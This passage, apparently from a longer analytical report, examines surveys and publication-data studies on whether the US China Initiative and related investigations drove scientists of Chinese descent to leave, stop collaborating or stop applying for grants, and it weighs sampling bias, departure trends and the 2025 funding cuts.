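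"Caught in the crossfire" also compares the survey sample with census data. Engineers and computer scientists made up 35% of the sample but 18% of the census group, and people aged 40 or under made up 30% of the sample but 63% of the census group. Part of the age gap probably arises because the census does not record tenure, so its figures are likely to include lecturers and other academics younger than the typical professor.

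The sample had too many engineers, who were more likely to avoid grants, which would inflate the figure for avoidance. It may also have had too few young faculty, who were more likely to think about leaving, which would make the 61% figure too low.

Neither effect is likely to be large. If engineers and computer scientists were 20 points more likely than everyone else to avoid grants, reducing their share of the sample from 35% to 18% would lower the overall figure by only 3.4 points. A 20-point difference between younger and older professors would raise the figure for leaving by 6.6 points, even if the whole age gap were real. Response bias is a more serious problem, and reweighting by age and field would not remove it.

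Outside researchers could use the individual answers to check some of this and to separate responses sent before Chen's case collapsed from those sent afterwards. Xie and colleagues keep the raw data confidential to protect respondents, but invite researchers who want access to contact them.

### Whether the three surveys agree

Xie and colleagues defend their results by noting that the Michigan and Arizona surveys also found widespread fear. The Michigan survey, which is the closer match, asked professors whether they felt safe, and 59% of its 295 respondents did not. In the AASF survey, 51% felt unsafe, or 72% including those who were unsure.

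A minimum share of invited faculty who felt unsafe can also be calculated from the Michigan survey, but not from the AASF one, because the Michigan team knew it had invited 927 people. Even if everyone who ignored the invitation felt safe, the 174 or so who felt unsafe would be 19% of those invited. This is well below 59%, but it is still a substantial share of the faculty in those associations.

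Results from the University of Michigan were similar. Ann Lin told Diverse: Issues In Higher Education that 64% of professors there did not feel safe. The university's association of Chinese professors polled its 370 members in July 2021 and received 123 replies. Nearly 20% of respondents said they had been investigated in connection with research collaborations in China, most often by the university.

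The Arizona survey is harder to use as confirmation because its questions were different. The table compares the Arizona results for Chinese scientists with the closest results from the AASF survey.

| Subject | AASF survey | Arizona survey |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 51% do not feel safe as researchers; 21% are unsure | 50.7% feel considerable fear or anxiety about US government surveillance |
| Work with China | 65% worry about collaborating | 40.6% of those with recent China research had limited communication |
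| Funding | 45% of those who had held federal grants want to avoid applying | 38.4% have had difficulty getting funding because of race, nationality or origin |
| Leaving | 61% have thought about leaving | 42.1% of foreign citizens said the Initiative or FBI investigations had affected their plans to stay |

The 51% and 50.7% in the first row are close partly by coincidence, because people can feel physically unsafe without fearing surveillance, and the reverse. A professor might, for example, feel unsafe only because of street violence. In the second row, the AASF figure measures worry and the Arizona one measures a change in behaviour. One funding question is about people who do not want to apply for money, while the other is about people who had trouble getting it. On leaving, Lee and Li asked only foreign citizens and named the investigations as the cause, while the AASF figure includes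 US citizens and people with any reason to go.

The surveys do agree loosely, in that each found that a large share of its respondents of Chinese descent were afraid. It would be surprising for three teams to find this if most of the population were at ease. But the agreement can't show that any of the percentages is right. If frightened people were more likely to answer all three surveys, all three percentages would be too high and the surveys would still agree. The AASF and Michigan teams both recruited through associations, so some professors may have answered both surveys. The Arizona survey's comparison group is a better safeguard against overrepresenting frightened people than the number of surveys.

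### No later survey from the Forum

The Asian American Scholar Forum does not appear to have repeated its survey, which ran from December 2021 to March 2022. Its research page, *Educate Through Data Collection & Analysis*, lists only the 2022 report, and its home page still featured the survey in November 2026. In 2023 the Forum was also collecting data on a different subject, border stops.

Junming Huang, one of the paper's authors, told Physics World in 2023 that changes in Chinese scientists' attitudes had taken a year to appear after the Initiative began, and that it would take longer to see a change now that the Initiative had ended. The paper's survey could not have detected the first change because it was conducted only once, more than three years after the Initiative began. Detecting a change since the Initiative ended would require asking the same questions again.

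## Did scientists leave, stop collaborating or stop applying for grants?

Scientists of Chinese descent left the United States in growing numbers from 2010 to 2021, but the number moving to China did not grow at a faster percentage rate after the China Initiative began. The evidence that the investigations reduced research output is stronger. The federal grant figures that Xie and colleagues cite start in 2011, too early to isolate the Initiative's effect.

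### How researchers counted departures

Xie and colleagues inferred moves from the institutions that scientists list on their papers. They searched Microsoft Academic Graph, a database of more than 200 million papers, for authors with one of 832 common Chinese surnames. They counted an author as having left the United States if the author's first paper listed a US institution and a later paper listed only foreign ones. They dated the departure to the year of the author's first paper after the last one with a US address.

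This method does not depend on who chooses to answer a questionnaire, but it misses people who changed their surname, mostly women after marriage, and people who left the country and stopped publishing. It also includes some people who are not of Chinese descent, because surnames such as Lee are common in other groups too.

The largest gap is probably scientists who had already published in China before they moved to the US. An earlier study using Elsevier's journal database covered these scientists and found that more than 4,500 of them returned to China from the US in 2017, about double the number in 2010, according to Physics World. The 2022 preprint by Xie and colleagues reports only 914 moves to China for 2017. Because the totals differ so much, the trend in each count is more informative than its size.

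Even the trend around 2018 has to be interpreted carefully. Papers can take a year or more to appear, so a scientist who left in early 2019 might not be counted until 2020 or 2021. Enforcement may also have changed which addresses scientists listed on their papers. A professor with posts in both countries who gave up the American one to avoid an inquiry would count as a departure, even if he already spent most of the year in China.

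### Whether departures sped up after 2018

The published paper counts departures to all countries. According to SCCEI, these rose from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021, and the share of departing scientists going to mainland China or Hong Kong rose from 48% to 67%. SCCEI also reports that departures increased by 75% after the Initiative began, and takes this as evidence that the Initiative pushed scientists out.

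The preprint counts only moves to China and gives a figure for every year, so growth before 2018 can be compared with growth after it. The last two columns of the table are calculated from those figures.

| Field | 2010 | 2018 | 2021 | Growth a year, 2010–2018 | Growth a year, 2018–2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering and computer science | 77 | 196 | 298 | 12% | 15% |
| Mathematics and physical science | 149 | 416 | 639 | 14% | 15% |
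| Life science | 131 | 393 | 478 | 15% | 7% |
| Social sciences | 13 | 57 | 75 | 20% | 10% |
| All fields | 370 | 1,062 | 1,490 | 14% | 12% |

After 2018, the annual total grew faster in number of people but slightly slower in percentage terms. It rose by about 87 people a year before 2018 and about 143 a year afterwards, so Xie and colleagues were right about the number of people when they wrote in the preprint that the trend "picked up speed". But a total that grows by a steady percentage also adds more people each year. The percentage growth rate rose a little in engineering and the physical sciences and roughly halved in the life sciences, the field in which the NIH was running its inquiries.

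SCCEI does not give the base for the published 75% increase, so it may be weaker evidence of a change than it looks. If the base is 2018, about 1,500 scientists left that year, and growth rose from roughly 7% a year to 20%. Growth at those two rates would produce only about 17,200 departures over the 12 years, well below the paper's total of 19,955. Constant growth of 10% a year, with no change in 2018, would produce about 19,500 and make the yearly average for 2019–2021 about 74% higher than the average for 2010–2018. The 75% may therefore be a comparison of averages, which would come out about the same without any acceleration. The paper's abstract describes a "steady increase".

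Three years is a short period to judge, and the pandemic fell in the middle of it. Moves to China rose by only 42 in 2020, when travel was hardest, and then by 275 in 2021, when some postponed moves probably went ahead. The Initiative could have increased departures while closed borders reduced them, so the counts neither show that it sped up departures nor rule it out.

China's growing research budgets could explain much of the long rise in departures. Beijing launched its Thousand Talents recruitment programme in 2008 and a version for younger scientists in 2011, years before the Initiative. Xie and colleagues list research money, prestige and pay among China's attractions. The destinations also suggest that China was drawing scientists. Departures to mainland China and Hong Kong roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021, from about 430 to 1,760, while departures to everywhere else rose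 by about 85%, as calculated from the published shares. If fear of the US government were the main cause, moves to Canada and Europe should have risen more sharply too. This evidence is only suggestive, because frightened scientists with family in China may well prefer to move there.

### Departures since 2021

The most quoted recent figures come from a 2026 working paper by Shihang Ru, Heiwai Tang, Bernard Yeung and Xinbei Zhou. They tracked 1.2 million authors in highly selective journals and found that the number of ethnically Chinese scientists returning to China rose from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022, according to the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions' *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*. Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026) cites this rise as part of its coverage of people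 leaving America. However, the figures include returnees from every country, and only somewhat more than half of them over the whole period came from the US.

Part of the rise may also be because returnees have become much easier to detect. Someone who went home in 2004 and then published only in less selective journals would not appear in the data. In the journals the data cover, the share of papers with an author based in China grew from about 4% in 2003 to 27% in 2022.

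The Stanford brief also reports that the share of Chinese nationals still in the United States five years after earning a US science doctorate fell from more than 90% for early-2000s graduates to roughly 83% for more recent ones.

Departures look even less dramatic among US-trained scientists of all nationalities. *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) linked doctoral dissertations from 1980 to 2019 to the graduates' later papers. About 10% of graduates who were still publishing had left the United States within five years and 25% within 15, and these rates had been stable for decades. That stability rules out a general exodus, though the average could hide a rise among Chinese graduates.

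*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, followed 100 AI researchers who had taken their first degree in China and were working at US institutions. They came from an existing sample of 675 authors at NeurIPS 2019, a leading AI conference. Six years later, 87 were still at US institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries.

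The sample is small, and AI is an unusual field. Of the 87 who stayed, 41 worked for US companies, where pay is high and few people depend on federal grants. Biologists who depended on NIH grants had more reason to worry. Even so, most of the AI researchers stayed through the whole Initiative and the pandemic. Only 13% left, while 61% of professors in the AASF survey had thought about leaving.

In a newer, preliminary count of professors, the group that the AASF surveyed, researchers at Princeton and Harvard identified 668 tenured or tenure-track scientists of Chinese descent who left US posts for other countries between 2022 and 2026. The Wall Street Journal published the figure, which is reported in 星島日報's *頂尖華人科學家正在加速離開美國* (2026), an article in a Chinese-language American newspaper. The AASF's sample alone included more than 700 professors who had thought about leaving. Since the sample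 was only part of the Chinese-American faculty, most of those who considered leaving have evidently not done so.

### The funding cuts since 2025

Recent departures are harder to attribute to profiling, because the federal government has given scientists of every background a new reason to leave. In early 2025 it terminated or froze nearly $3 billion in grants from the NIH and the National Science Foundation (NSF), affecting about 3,800 projects. *Survey of young researchers raises concerns over future of science in U.S* (Powell, 2026) reports that when Azoulay and colleagues surveyed young biomedical scientists that March, almost a quarter of those who had expected to stay in the country no longer expected to.

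The response rate was 8.3%, about as low as Arizona's. But Azoulay and colleagues had compiled their list of 13,240 students and postdocs for a study of how laboratories are managed, so they did not recruit through groups with a stake in science policy. The drop was larger among foreign trainees than among Americans. Agarwal reports in *Study Shows Early-Career Scientists in the U.S. Are Rethinking Their Future* that it was largest among Europeans, followed by Indians and Latin Americans. A programme aimed at China cannot explain why the drop was largest among Europeans.

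The cuts make the figure of 668 harder to interpret, because a Chinese-American professor who left in 2025 may have been reacting to a cancelled grant, the renewed investigations or both.

Reasons for leaving can be mixed, as they were for the statistician Jun Liu, who gave up a tenured post at Harvard in 2025 to build a new department at Tsinghua University in Beijing. He had accepted the offer shortly before the 2024 election, so the cuts cannot have prompted his move. 胡 (2026), in *华裔科学家正加速“叛离”美国，中国接得住吗？*, a column based on the Wall Street Journal's interview with him, reports that the pay was no better and that Liu wanted to be near his mother. Liu also complained of anti-Chinese feeling in the US, mainly because of its effect on his work after the move. He had to cancel joint projects with his Harvard colleagues because naming him as a co-author might have caused them trouble.

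### Collaboration and research output

Qingnan Xie (not the Yu Xie of the AASF survey) and Freeman say research ties between the US and China began to weaken in 2018. But to find out whether the investigations hurt American science, researchers need to know what would have happened without them. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) estimates this for the NIH's inquiries using difference-in-differences. This method compares the change over time in a group affected by a policy with the change over the same period in a similar, unaffected group, and attributes the difference to the policy.

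The affected group was 35,140 life scientists in the US who had published with someone in China between 2010 and 2014. The comparison group was 78,086 who had published with partners in other foreign countries but not in China. Scientists in the affected group averaged 5.9 papers a year in PubMed, the main index of biomedical research, from 2015 to 2018, before the inquiries, and 5.8 from 2019 to 2021. Those in the comparison group averaged 3.0 in both periods.

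After adjusting for ethnicity and earlier productivity, Jia and colleagues estimate that the affected scientists published 2.1% fewer papers, or about one fewer every eight years for the average scientist. Citations to the affected scientists' PubMed papers fell more, by 10.1% relative to the comparison group. Some of that drop may reflect fewer readers in China rather than worse science, since papers without a Chinese co-author may attract less attention there.

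The pandemic probably doesn't explain the whole gap, although China's border stayed closed longer than most. Jia and colleagues report that the gap began to open in 2019, before Covid, and that the losses were larger in fields that relied more on NIH money and on work with China. Their method can't separate the effect of the NIH's letters from that of the China Initiative, which began within three months of them and worried many of the same people.

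The study also defines the affected group by ties to China rather than by ancestry, and only 28.5% of the group was Asian. It is therefore mainly evidence that working with China became damaging for scientists of any background. Within the group, Asian scientists were harmed more, as one would expect if they had more to fear. In interviews with 12 scientists, several said they had become less willing to start projects with colleagues in China, which fits the cuts in collaboration that respondents reported to the Arizona team.

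Jia and colleagues also found that scientists with ties to China became more likely to leave the US after 2018 than those in the comparison group. This is better evidence on whether the investigations pushed people out than raw departure counts, because it allows for trends that affected both groups. But Jia and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive, and China was also recruiting scientists who already had partners there.

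### Students who never came

The clearest effect on migration may be among people who had not yet moved to the US. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) compares 129,000 doctoral students with and without ethnically Chinese names, using the CVs that researchers post on ORCID, a public registry. After 2016, the chance that students with Chinese names would enroll at a US university fell by 3.5 percentage points relative to the others, or about 15% of the average rate. The drop was 5.7 points for those whose previous degree came from a top university. The paper estimates that the US lost about 5,760 Chinese doctoral students between 2016 and 2019.

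China's rise is a weak explanation for this result, because the missing students mostly enrolled in other English-speaking countries and the chance of enrolling in China did not increase.

The effect was smaller among people who had already studied in the US. The chance that an ethnically Chinese graduate's first job was in the US fell by 3.6 percentage points, or about 4%. Graduates taking jobs in other English-speaking countries account for less than a quarter of that drop. The rest must have gone elsewhere, probably often to China, so for this group it is harder to rule out that Chinese employers attracted them.

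Flynn and colleagues estimate that ethnically Chinese researchers in the US became 8% to 11% less productive and 10% more likely to stop publishing.

All of these comparisons start in 2016. The enrolment gap began to open that year, more than two years before Sessions announced the China Initiative, so the Initiative can't have started the decline, although it may have deepened it. Flynn and colleagues attribute the effects to a general sense of hostility that began with the 2016 election campaign. They cite the effects they found among people whom prosecutors had little reason to target, including ethnically Chinese scientists from third countries, and the larger declines in Chinese enrolment in Republican-leaning states. If they are right, ending the Initiative would have removed only part of the cause of the chilling effect.

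### Applications for federal grants

The evidence on grant applications is the most limited. Xie and colleagues cite a report in *Science* that applications to the NSF fell by 17% between 2011 and 2020, and by 28% among Asian American scientists. They cite it alongside their own finding that 45% of professors who had held federal grants wanted to avoid applying for more.

The main problem is that the Initiative began in November 2018, after most of the period had passed. If applications fell at an even pace, more than three-quarters of the drop came before it. With figures for only the start and end of the period, we can't tell whether the gap between Asian American and other applicants widened after 2018 or had opened years earlier. Applications also fell 17% overall, so something was discouraging applicants in general.

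The category "Asian American" is also a poor match because it includes people of Indian, Korean and Vietnamese descent. The NSF does not require applicants to state their race, so the figure would also fall if more people left the question blank. This is plausible, since a third of the Arizona respondents with Chinese surnames gave no ethnicity.

The study by Jia and colleagues offers indirect evidence about grant applications. Citations to NIH-funded papers fell by about 18% more among scientists with ties to China than in the comparison group, twice the gap for all PubMed papers. These scientists may have applied for less NIH money, but they may also have applied as before and received less, or lost grants they already had. Papers published between 2019 and 2021 often drew on grants awarded before the inquiries began.

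Many of the professors who wanted to stop applying probably could not, since 95% of the AASF respondents who planned to continue said they relied on grants for their research. The funding agencies could check whether professors stopped by comparing the number of applications from scientists with Chinese names and from similar colleagues each year before and after 2018.
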